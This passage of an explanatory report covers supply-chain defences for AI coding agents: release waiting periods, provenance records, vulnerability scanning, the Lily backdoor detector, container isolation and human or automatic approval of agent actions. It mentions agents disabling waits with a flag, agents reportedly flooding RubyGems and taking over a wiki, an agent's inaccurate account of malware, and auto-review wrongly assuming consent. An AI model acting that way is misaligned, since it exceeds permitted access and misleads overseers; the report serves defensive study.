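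Agents can often change the settings that impose a wait. For example, adding "--cooldown 0" to the command turns off Bundler's wait. A registry can enforce the rule more firmly. gem.coop, a community server for Ruby packages, offers an address where new releases appear only after 48 hours. If an agent can reach no other registry, it can't avoid the wait by changing a setting.

### Provenance records

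A release's age shows how long others have had to examine it, and its provenance record shows where it came from. On npm, projects get these records automatically if they use Trusted Publishing, which replaces long-lived publishing credentials that attackers could steal. A maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow (a file of build instructions) may publish the package. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed token, and npm exchanges it for a credential that expires within minutes.

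The records are useful for detecting a sudden change in how a project publishes its releases. The axios attackers bypassed the project's usual automated process, so a rule that refused any release published by a different route from the last one would have blocked theirs. Such a rule has to run automatically, because agents almost never looked at this evidence in Shan's trials.

A valid provenance record does not mean that the code is harmless. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) describes an attack in June 2026 in which more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages carried a program that stole credentials, and all of them had valid records. The attackers used a maintainer's account to add a false release workflow to a temporary branch, a side copy of the project's code. npm checked the name of the workflow file but not which branch it was on. The records correctly named the temporary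 branch, but nobody had set a rule that releases must come from the main one. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another malicious npm package with a valid record in September.

In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed a flaw, which it called SlugFest, that let attackers obtain a valid record without breaking into any account. It worked as follows:

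1. A maintainer authorises a repository to publish a package but has not yet published anything from it.
2. The maintainer later renames, moves or deletes the repository, which frees its old name.
3. An attacker creates a new repository with that name and adds a workflow file with the expected filename.
4. GitHub issues a genuine token for the attacker's workflow, and npm accepts it and publishes the attacker's version.

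GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the token. But npm compared only the names until the first successful publication, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). A Bloom researcher pointed out that checking the name does not confirm who owns the repository.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million downloads a month between them. That averages only several hundred downloads each, so most were small. Bloom tested the attack on its own package, and Zorz reports that nobody knows whether criminals used the attack. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) adds that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. Agents therefore do encounter such packages, although the block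 doesn't show that this one contained malware.

A careful user could easily have missed the attack, because the provenance record would have named a repository that the maintainer had chosen, and no earlier record from that repository would have existed for comparison. Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, and GitHub announced a change on October 2. Unused authorisations now expire after 48 hours, and the first successful publication ties the package to the repository's permanent number.

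Provenance would also have offered limited protection against the XZ attacker, a maintainer who could have produced a genuine record for a malicious release. But it might have made the attack riskier. The trigger for the backdoor was only in the release archives, and a rule that releases must be built from the public repository would have forced the attacker to put the trigger in the repository, where others could read it.

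### The newest release or an older one

Waiting periods keep agents away from new releases, but YUL, a tool that Sharma and colleagues published in November 2026, steers agents toward them. It is meant to correct agents that recall an outdated version from their training data. YUL runs as a hook in the Claude Code and OpenCode harnesses. Before an agent adds a dependency, YUL looks up the latest release in the registry. It blocks exact versions older than that release, ranges that exclude it, and packages that do not exist. A blocked agent gets a message with the version it should use and has to try again.

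Sharma and colleagues tested YUL on 60 programming tasks covering six package systems, running each task three times. Without YUL, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash chose an outdated version in 39% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 29%. With YUL, DeepSeek moved to the latest release in 52 of 54 such runs and Opus in 39 of 42.

Much of the problem comes from GitHub Actions, where both models chose outdated components in all 30 runs, apparently from memory. Excluding those runs, the rates of outdated choices fall to 22% for DeepSeek and 10% for Opus. Agents did best where the usual install command automatically looks up the newest version, as in npm. They also chose some older versions deliberately, because a newer release would not have worked with the rest of the program. YUL counts any version except the newest as outdated, whether or not it has a known vulnerability.

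YUL would have made matters worse on the morning of the litellm attack. While PyPI listed the compromised 1.82.8 as the latest release, YUL would have blocked an agent that requested the last harmless version and directed it to 1.82.8 instead. Sharma and colleagues object that waiting periods leave projects on outdated versions for longer.

Both sides have a point, because they are worried about different risks. Known vulnerabilities are much more common than malware. In the pull requests that Singla and colleagues studied, agents chose a vulnerable version in 2.46% of cases, whereas only slightly more than 1 in 10,000 installs of litellm over a year were bad, even though attackers had targeted that package. But frequency alone doesn't determine which risk matters more, because malware can steal credentials within seconds, while many vulnerabilities never cause harm in a particular program.

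Suppose a package has three recent versions. Version 3.1 is 40 days old and has a serious published vulnerability. Version 3.2 came out two days ago and fixes it. Version 3.3 came out this morning with new features. YUL would require 3.3, and a strict seven-day wait would keep the project on 3.1. The best choice is probably 3.2, which fixes the vulnerability and has had two days of scrutiny. Bagmar and Saraf's tool would choose 3.2 because it recommends the lowest version that fixes the problem.

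If an agent asks for an exact version, YUL and a waiting period can together block every choice, because YUL accepts only the newest release and the waiting period may prevent its installation. Asking for a range such as "3.1 or later" avoids this conflict. YUL accepts the range because it includes the newest release, and the package manager can then pick the newest version that has completed its wait. In the example, that version would be the vulnerable 3.1, so the project would still need an exception for security fixes.

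Package managers handle these exceptions in different ways. When Dependabot proposes a security fix, it also overrides the waits built into pnpm and newer versions of Yarn so that they don't block the fix. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait automatically if the version in use has a published vulnerability. Under Cargo's design, the developer has to request the new version by its exact number, and the lock file records the choice, so there is no standing exception to remove later.

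A narrow exception is safer than a broad one. If the rule admits every version newer than the vulnerable one, it lets in 3.3 as well as 3.2, and an attacker who has stolen a maintainer's account could publish malware as the next release. The exception should also depend on an entry in a vulnerability database rather than on the release notes, because an attacker can describe any release as an urgent fix.

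Even a narrow exception carries some risk of malware in exchange for removing a known flaw, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how the program is used. A public website may need the fix within hours, while a tool that runs only on a company's internal network can often wait the full week. Neither the registry nor the vulnerability database records how the program is used, so someone who knows the program has to supply that information.

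## Machine inspection of code

A pre-install check can block a vulnerable version only after someone has found the vulnerability, and a waiting period helps only if someone finds the malware before the wait ends. Most people never read the code in the packages they install, so machines that read it could add a check that barely existed before.

Ciocarlie and colleagues point out that machines have an advantage with vulnerabilities. Writing an attack that exploits a flaw is hard, but testing whether the attack works is usually easy and gives a clear result, so an agent can keep trying until it succeeds. No such test exists for malice, because running a program again won't show what its author intended. A program that reads saved passwords, for example, may be a password manager or malware.

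### Old flaws in well-read projects

curl, a tool and library for transferring data over networks, runs on more than 30 billion devices, according to Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*. For years its maintainers have used programs that search source code for common mistakes. They also use fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it fail. If Raymond's law works anywhere, curl should have had few vulnerabilities left.

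Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, estimates in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the project in eight to ten months, and that probably a dozen or more of the bugs were vulnerabilities. The June 2026 release of curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of which had been in the code for 25 years. The AI security company AISLE found six of the 18, though not necessarily the 25-year-old one. Another 22 fixes were due in the October release, according to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (Stenberg, 2026).

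A release between those two fixed nine more, by Stenberg's count. The three releases contain 49 of the 237 security fixes in curl's history of almost 30 years, or about a fifth.

Anthropic has searched code on a larger scale, using several Claude models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which it at first gave only to selected organisations. By November 2, 2026, it had reported 5,087 findings to 680 open source projects, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). These projects include Linux, OpenSSL and the database PostgreSQL.

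About two-thirds of the dashboard's findings that have a public CVE record, the standard entry for a known vulnerability, are memory errors. Studies of Chromium OS and OpenSSL suggest that human reviewers miss many such errors. But the high share may partly reflect how easy memory errors are for a machine to confirm, since they often crash the program.

Code that one model has searched may still contain many flaws that a better model can find. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Most of the 271 were probably already in the code when the older model searched it.

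A single scan by a strong model can also miss a lot. When Mythos Preview examined curl in the spring of 2026, it reported five problems. The maintainers confirmed one as a low-severity vulnerability, according to heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. Most of the flaws that curl fixed in June and October were probably already in the code during that scan. These discoveries show that machines find flaws people have missed, but the share of all flaws they find is unknown because nobody knows how many remain.

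### How many findings are real

Anthropic sends some of its models' findings to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each problem and judge how serious it is. It sends others directly to maintainers, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them.

| Stage | Findings by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
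| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. That rate may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the 94.2% also includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reported findings after discovering that many were duplicates of one another.

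The models are less reliable at judging severity. By May 2026, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real (90.6%), but only 1,094 as high or critical (62.4%), so the model had overrated almost a third of the real ones.

Maintainers may judge reports more strictly than outside firms do. Mythos Preview reported four other problems in curl. According to heise, the maintainers rejected three because the documentation already explained the behaviour, and classed the fourth as an ordinary bug.

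Five findings are too few to measure how often the model is wrong, and curl may have fewer exploitable flaws left than most projects because so many people and tools have searched it. Deciding what counts as a vulnerability is also difficult, since a mistake in code can be of no use to an attacker.

Linux maintainers have the same difficulty. According to new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, most of the bugs reported to the security team are "just regular bugs". The people reporting them often don't know which kinds of attack the kernel is supposed to withstand. A model can read that information if somebody has written it down, but for many projects only the maintainers know it.

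### What the findings cost maintainers

Somebody still has to decide whether each finding matters, fix the code and publish a new release. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau as saying that reports to the Linux kernel's security list rose from two or three a week to five to ten a day over about two years, ending in the spring of 2026. Most of the recent reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

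curl was receiving more than one security report a day by May, four to five times the rate of 2024. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg describes the reports as detailed, long and better than ever before. Better reports take more work, since maintainers can quickly dismiss a bad one but have to investigate a good one.

In July the curl maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month to recover. Stenberg writes that they could finally review the features and changes other people had proposed. Vulnerability reports had been taking time away from reviewing new code, where people have the best chance of stopping the next flaw. He did not yet know whether attackers had benefited from the pause, but said he would be surprised if they had.

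Tarreau also began seeing duplicate reports every day, in which two people had found the same bug with different tools. Different AI tools therefore seem to find many of the same flaws, so a second tool may add fewer new findings than its full list suggests. An attacker with similar tools could presumably find those flaws too, which makes slow repairs more dangerous.

Repairs have been slow. Anthropic knew of fixes for only 12% of the findings it had reported by November, although some projects may have fixed flaws without announcing it. In May the company said that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

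Companies that fix their own code seem to move faster than open source projects. Customers of a product that Anthropic sells for this purpose used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks. Anthropic says the difference is largely because open source fixes usually depend on volunteers and private disclosure.

Linus Torvalds has asked people who use AI to find bugs to read the documentation and write a fix before reporting anything, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. Another kernel maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, already works this way with his own AI bug-finding machine and takes responsibility for the fixes he submits. This saves the other maintainers work, but they still have to review the fixes.

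### AI reviewers for new changes

Scans of finished code find flaws that users may already have installed. An AI reviewer that reads each change before it is merged could stop some of these flaws earlier. Several products, including GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, now offer such reviews.

The accuracy of AI code reviewers is hard to measure. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) describes early tests that compared the AI's comments with those human reviewers had written about the same change. An AI reviewer could lose points for a correct comment that no person had made, or for making the same point as a human reviewer in different words.

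Some newer benchmarks check the result by running code. One turns each problem that human reviewers identified into an automated test. This removes the dependence on wording, but because the benchmark includes only problems that people noticed, it can't show whether a machine would catch the flaws that people miss.

Other researchers reintroduce a vulnerability that a project has already fixed and check whether the AI reviewer flags it. They know the right answer even if the project's original reviewers missed the flaw. But a model may have memorized a well-known fix from its training data, and it would then do better on the test than on new code.

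Most of these tests assume that contributors are honest and measure how well AI reviewers catch mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on malicious contributions and found that they still miss many that are spread over time.

### Lily: comparing old and new behaviour

A machine can also look for malicious code by running it. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that looks for backdoors by comparing how two versions of a program behave. Lily records their system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file, connect to a network or start another program. A backdoor can do little harm without making such requests.

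Lily checks a new version in six steps:

1. It starts with a collection of inputs left over from tests of earlier versions.
2. It runs the new version on these inputs and records which types of system call each one triggers. These combinations define the new version's normal behaviour.
3. For ten minutes, a fuzzer makes random alterations to the inputs and keeps any that make the program do something no earlier input did.
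4. Lily runs the new version on each input the fuzzer kept. If the combination of system calls is one of the normal ones, the input passes.
5. If it isn't, Lily runs the old version on the same input. If the old version produces the same combination, the update did not cause the behaviour, and the input passes.
6. If the old version behaves differently, Lily raises an alarm. It lists the changed lines that the input activated and those that led to the unusual system calls.

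For example, in 2011 attackers tampered with a release of vsFTPd, a file transfer server, so that anyone who logged in with a username containing ":)" could take control of the machine. When Lily tests this release, the fuzzer eventually tries such a username. The program then opens a network connection and starts a command shell, which none of the older inputs cause it to do in combination. The previous release doesn't do this when it receives the same username, so Lily raises an alarm. Its report highlights seven of the 1,407 lines that the update changed.

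Lily needs both comparisons because legitimate updates also change what a program does. Suppose an update makes a text editor save a backup whenever someone opens a document. A tool that flagged all new behaviour would flag the backup, but Lily treats it as normal because ordinary inputs trigger it too. The second comparison accounts for programs that have always behaved oddly on rare inputs.

Kokkonis and colleagues measured how much each comparison contributes by running Lily on harmless changes:

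| What raises an alarm | False alarms, single commits | False alarms, whole releases |
|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the old version lacked | 10% | 58% |
| Any behaviour unusual for the new version | 14% | 20% |
| Only behaviour that is both | 0.2% | 4.3% |

They tested Lily on 13 backdoors in 13 open source programs. Three of the backdoors came from real attacks and ten were written by researchers. Each backdoor was put into one commit and into three or four releases, and every test was run 20 times because fuzzing is partly random. Lily detected the backdoor in 233 of 260 commit runs (90%) and 828 of 1,000 release runs (83%), and it caught every backdoored version at least once.

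One of the real attacks was the 2021 backdoor in PHP, which Lily caught in 16 of 20 runs. PHP's contributors found it themselves by reading the change. Lily might have helped more in a project where nobody was reading the changes. Kokkonis and colleagues don't include the XZ backdoor among the attacks they think Lily would have stopped.

The number of runs makes the results look more certain than they are, because the 260 attack runs tested only 13 different backdoors. The false alarm rate for releases is especially uncertain. Lily flagged two updates of libsndfile, a sound library, in every run, and these produced 40 of the 43 false alarms. Without that library, the rate would be 3 in 920, or 0.3%. The test covered only 50 harmless updates, and a result of two in 50 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%.

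Few packages could use Lily today because it needs a small program that feeds inputs to the software being tested. Its detection rates were lowest for old releases where that program was poor. Google's free fuzzing service, which relies on such programs, had helped to fix vulnerabilities in about 1,000 open source projects by August 2023, while npm alone already had 750,000 packages in 2019.

Lily also looks specifically for attacks in which a secret input activates hidden code. The axios and litellm malware needed no secret input because it attacked almost any machine that installed it. A tool that installed each new release in an isolated environment and recorded its system calls would be better suited to detecting that kind of malware.

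### Why most alarms would be false

Backdoors are so rare that, even with a false alarm rate of 4.3%, false alarms would greatly outnumber real ones. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 releases contain a backdoor. At the rates measured for releases, Lily would catch about 8 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 4,300 of the other 99,990, so roughly one alarm in 500 would be real.

If a fraction p of releases are malicious, and a tool catches a fraction d of those and wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is d × p ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p)). When p is tiny, the false alarm rate affects this share far more than the detection rate does. About one in 430 of Lily's alarms would be real if it caught all ten backdoors instead of 83% of them, compared with about one in 40 if its false alarm rate fell to 0.3%.

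The next table applies the formula to Lily and to an earlier tool by Ganz and colleagues, again assuming 10 malicious items in 100,000. Ganz and colleagues trained a model to spot unusual contributor behaviour in a project's history, similar to what Ciocarlie and colleagues hope agents will do. Kokkonis and colleagues report that the model caught 15 of 19 attacks, with a false alarm rate of 10.75%.

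| Tool | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lily, on single commits | 9 | 200 | 1 in 23 |
| Lily, on releases | 8 | 4,300 | 1 in 500 |
| Contributor behaviour model | 8 | 10,700 | 1 in 1,400 |

Checking each commit looks much better than checking each release, but a release can contain hundreds of commits. Version 8.22.0 of curl had 525. If Lily had an independent 0.2% chance of flagging each harmless commit, a release of that size would produce about one false alarm on average. Checking only the finished release would produce fewer false alarms, but the maintainers would learn of a backdoor later.

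Machine inspection could be worthwhile even if only one alarm in 500 were real. If a person needed 15 minutes to dismiss each false alarm, 4,300 of them would take 1,075 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. For a company or Linux distribution with millions of users, stopping eight backdoors might justify that much work. But someone who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms in a row may also dismiss the real one.

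Short reports reduce this risk. For the backdoored releases, Lily narrowed updates ranging from about 1,600 to 2.1 million lines down to a dozen lines or fewer on average. But Kokkonis and colleagues measured this only for real backdoors, and a false alarm could take longer to resolve because there is no malicious code to find.

### Screening whole registries

The same calculation applies to registry scanners, but malware is much more common among new packages than in updates to established ones. PyPI receives roughly 750 new projects and handles about 5 malware reports each day. If 5 of those new projects were malicious, a scanner with Lily's error rates on releases would catch about 4 of them and wrongly flag 32 others, so about one alarm in nine would be real. If the false alarm rate were 1%, more than a third of the alarms would be real.

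A scanner can produce useful results on new packages but overwhelm its operators when they run it on every update. Yet an attack can reach the most people through updates to popular packages. npm scans all releases and holds some for a person to examine, so the number of reviewers it needs depends heavily on how often the scan is wrong.

Language models could reduce false alarms by reading the code that a simpler scanner has flagged. They can judge whether an action fits the package's purpose, which a list of suspicious functions can't do. Claude Opus 4.8 did this for one package in Bagmar and Saraf's experiment, but that result doesn't show how often a model would be wrong across a registry.

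Evidence from agent skills suggests that scanners still make many mistakes. The three scanners that Xiong and Zhang compared disagreed about 38% of the skills. If each scanner simply labeled skills safe or unsafe, at least one was wrong every time they disagreed, so their average error rate was at least 12.7%. Only 0.9% of the skills in the April 2026 study of ClawHub were malicious, so most of these errors would probably be false alarms or disagreements about what counts as unsafe.

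Agents can also create more packages for registries to screen. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) reports that someone uploaded more than 2,000 junk packages to RubyGems on May 11 and 12, 2026. The registry suspended new sign-ups for about four days. Another 83 packages followed on June 18.

In September, the researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx attributed the packages to a group of OpenAI agents. A language model had written the packages, and hundreds had "oai" in their names. Anyone could have chosen those names, but the researchers also found that the June packages fetched 49 of the same files as agents that had taken over a German wiki that spring. Many of the May packages collected public data from British local government websites. The agents were apparently using the registry to gather information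 for a task, not to infect people who installed the packages.

Such packages are hard to screen even if the uploader means no harm. They contact outside websites for no obvious reason, as malware often does, so a scanner might reasonably flag every one. Two thousand packages in two days is also more than PyPI normally receives. At five minutes each, a person would need about 170 hours to review them, which would delay the review of real malware uploaded at the same time. Suspending sign-ups spared RubyGems some of that work, but it prevented honest newcomers from creating accounts.

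## Containment, human approval and responsibility

Scanners and the people who review their alerts miss some malware, so malicious packages will sometimes reach the machines where agents work. The damage depends on what a package can access once it runs, how soon somebody notices, and whom they tell.

### One credential thief, four arrangements

Isolation combines three limits. The agent works in a separate environment, such as a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer), which holds the project's files but none of the user's credentials. Programs in this environment can contact only the addresses that a network rule allows. Any keys the task needs expire within minutes or hours and give access only to what the task requires.

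Suppose an agent is adding PDF export to a company's website and installs an invented package called pdf-quick. During installation, the package takes a few seconds to search the machine for keys and send them to the attacker's server. The developer's laptop holds a key to the company's cloud account, a token for publishing npm packages and saved browser logins, but the task requires only a key to a test database.

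| Arrangement | What the package finds | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs on the laptop with the developer's permissions | Cloud key, publishing token, browser logins, test key, source code | Copy customer data and publish malware in the developer's name until someone cancels each credential |
| Separate environment | Test key, source code | Read the code, and use the test database until someone cancels the key |
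| Separate environment and a one-hour key | The same | Read the code, and use the test database for up to an hour |
| Separate environment, a one-hour key, and connections only to the registry and the test database | The same | Damage the test database, but receive nothing unless the package finds a way out through an allowed address |

Most of the benefit comes from the separate environment, because it removes credentials the task doesn't need. An expiring key helps less, since an automated attacker can copy a small database within seconds of getting it. Expiry does help against attackers who collect thousands of keys and try them days later.

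Build processes need the same separation. The security scanner that probably exposed litellm's publishing credentials did not need them, and it could not have exposed them if it had run without access to them.

How well a network rule works depends on which addresses it allows. OpenAI (2026) lets its own Codex agents contact expected addresses, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. One blocked address is pastebin.com, where anyone can post text. Malware can send data out through any allowed site that accepts uploads from strangers. Even the registry is such a site, because pdf-quick could carry the attacker's own publishing token and use it to upload data. A rule that permits downloads but not uploads would close that route.

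The timing of the rule also matters. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex agents have no network access by default, but the cloud version first runs a setup phase with network access to install the project's dependencies. Most malicious PyPI packages attack during installation, so they would run while the network was still open. The limit on the agent would come too late to stop pdf-quick unless the setup phase had its own strict list.

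The agent's own key is the hardest to keep out of the environment because the agent needs it to use the model. Vyskočil and colleagues note that the litellm malware tried to steal such keys, and they conclude that the key has to stay hidden even from the program that uses it. A helper program outside the container can keep it hidden by adding it to each outgoing request. Malware inside the container could still send requests at the developer's expense, but it could not steal the key.

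### What leaves the container

Isolation does not protect the people who use the finished product. The event-stream malware targeted users of the Copay app, so isolating every Copay developer's computer would not have protected those users.

A bad package can also spread beyond the container through the project's dependency list. If the agent adds pdf-quick to the list and someone merges the change, colleagues and build servers will install it on machines that may hold more credentials than the agent had. At the summit that Rahman and colleagues describe, one participant's company checks each package the first time anyone brings it in, keeps its own copy for later installs and periodically rechecks the copies. Other companies rebuild their containers every 30 days or so. Rebuilding removes anything malware left behind, but it also reinstalls the malware if the package is still on the list.

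Containers can also fail. Vyskočil and colleagues assume that malware cannot break out of the container, and their design offers no protection if it does.

### Records in place of a frozen laptop

On an unattended server, no user is there to notice a freeze or a slow login, so monitoring software has to detect such signs. It could raise an alarm when a machine suddenly runs thousands of processes, when logins take twice as long after an update, or when a new release contacts an address that earlier releases never contacted.

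Someone then has to trace the alarm to a package. This took the FutureSearch engineer and Claude 27 minutes. With a record of each installation, he could have looked up what had arrived just before the trouble began. A useful record would contain:

1. the name, exact version, file hash and registry of the package and of each transitive dependency
2. the time, the command, and the request or project file that led the agent to run it
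3. whether a person, a standing rule or an automatic reviewer allowed it
4. which programs started afterwards, which files outside the project they opened, and which addresses they tried to contact, including blocked ones

Codex can already record much of this. OpenAI says the records can include users' requests, approval decisions, command results, and the connections that the network rule allowed or blocked. Ordinary security logs show that a program started, while these records help explain why. When a security tool at OpenAI flags something Codex did, another AI agent reads the records and gives its analysis to the security team. OpenAI doesn't mention a separate record for each installed package, so someone would have to work out package names and versions from the commands and their output.

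The harness should write the records and store them where neither the agent nor a package can alter them, because malware with the developer's permissions could delete a log on the same machine. The agent's own account of what happened is not enough, as Claude's first explanation of the litellm malware showed.

A company's security team needs the whole record so that it can cancel exposed credentials and find other machines with the same release. The registry needs the package's name, version and hash and a description of what the package did, but not the user's requests or source code, which may be confidential. OpenAI describes warnings to its own security team but none to registries. A system that warns only its own company's security team protects that company but does not replace a user who warns everyone else.

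A company that makes a harness could combine evidence from many users before reporting. Suppose all 40 environments that installed version 2.1 of a package tried to reach the same unknown address, and none of the 500 that installed version 2.0 did. One report with that comparison would be more convincing than 40 separate ones, and quicker for the registry to assess. Combining evidence would not detect malware that waits for a particular victim, because hardly any environment would show unusual behaviour.

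### How often people approve

People almost always agree when a harness asks for permission to run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

If nearly all requests are harmless, an attentive person would approve nearly all of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't tire, approved about 99% of the requests it examined.

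Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% after testers had seen 50 or more requests.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands (89%). The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 that it allowed, so adding an ordinary human approver would have helped very little.

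The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at risk, so developers might do better on their own machines. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in auto mode, which it made the default for several plans in August 2026. But the test commands were plainly dangerous, while a command that installs a poisoned release looks routine, so people may catch fewer than 13.6% of bad packages.

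The 13.6% figure is the closest available substitute for the missing measurement of how often people stop a bad installation. If people stop 13.6% of bad installations, rather than the 5% assumed earlier, agents that install three times as often would have to catch about 71% of bad packages, instead of 68%, to keep compromises from rising.

People seem to overestimate how careful they are. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests, allowing several answers. Almost half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

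Many users have turned off approval requests. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent do almost anything. New Claude Code users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

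Even an attentive user may learn little from an approval request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most products show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make the command's effect clear. One example is "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the file contains. An install command has the same problem, because it does not show the package's code.

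### Every command or only exceptions

People might be more attentive if agents asked for their approval less often. In one snapshot of Codex use at OpenAI, which Trębacz and colleagues call illustrative, agents took 10,000 actions. All but 720 stayed inside the isolated environment and ran without approval. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and asked the user in three. A rule requiring human approval for every action outside the environment would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three.

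In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether fewer requests lead to better decisions. The participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Who decides | Participants | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
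|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 44 | 10 | 53.9% |
| The user writes standing rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 on average | 39.6% |

Asking people only about exceptions didn't make them more careful here, even though the ten actions they saw included all seven unrequested ones. Standing rules did worst. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked.

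This was a weak test of rare exceptions, since ten requests in 18 actions is still frequent. The session was also too short for much fatigue to build up. Some of the unrequested actions were harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, so participants may have approved them because they liked the idea.

Exceptions for packages are most useful when the user knows something the agent doesn't, such as whether a registry belongs to the company or whether the project needs a new package. Anthropic's auto mode makes a similar distinction by default. It lets agents install packages the project already lists, but has a rule against running code from outside repositories that the agent has no basis to trust.

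Like any approved list, this exemption lets through a poisoned release of a package already on the list, and a person who saw the familiar name would probably approve it too. A waiting period is better suited to stopping that kind of attack.

People may also judge a decision better when it comes as part of a plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. They probably reject many of those plans because they wanted something different, not because they saw a danger. Still, "add pdf-quick, first published nine days ago, to export PDFs" gives a person more to question than an install command. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63.6% said they check a request more carefully when it is unexpected.

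Approval at the end of the work comes too late to prevent some harms. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six levels of autonomy. At the second highest, a person approves only the finished result, such as a pull request. That person can keep a bad package out of the product, but the package has already run on the agent's machine. Auto mode in Anthropic's harness normally turns to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In an unattended run there is nobody to ask, so the harness ends the session.

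Automatic reviewers miss things too. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode allowed 17% of 52 real agent actions that had gone too far. In these cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

### Who answers for an agent's choice

A company that sells software is still responsible for the packages its agent chooses. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices, requires manufacturers to "exercise due diligence when integrating components sourced from third parties". This includes open source packages that volunteers give away. The Act makes no exception for packages chosen by an agent, so the duty applies even if no employee saw the package's name. Hosting a package also does not make a registry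 its distributor, unless the registry supplies it commercially.

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance likewise assigns the decision about which actions need approval to designers or operators, not the agent. An employee who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day has little control over what gets installed, far less than the people who decide which credentials and networks the agent can reach.

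The due diligence duty does not apply yet. Most of the law takes effect on December 11, 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The law suggests four kinds of check, depending on the risk: whether the component carries the CE mark of conformity with EU rules, whether it receives regular security updates, whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it, and whether it passes further security tests.

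Software could do the first three checks automatically, but they would not have shown that litellm 1.82.8 was malicious in the first minutes after its release. A company could therefore make these checks and still ship malicious code. Whether the company had done enough would depend on how much further testing the risk called for.

A separate EU directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, and a failure to provide security updates can count as a defect. This gives companies a reason to invest in isolation and monitoring, but it does not make malware easier to find.

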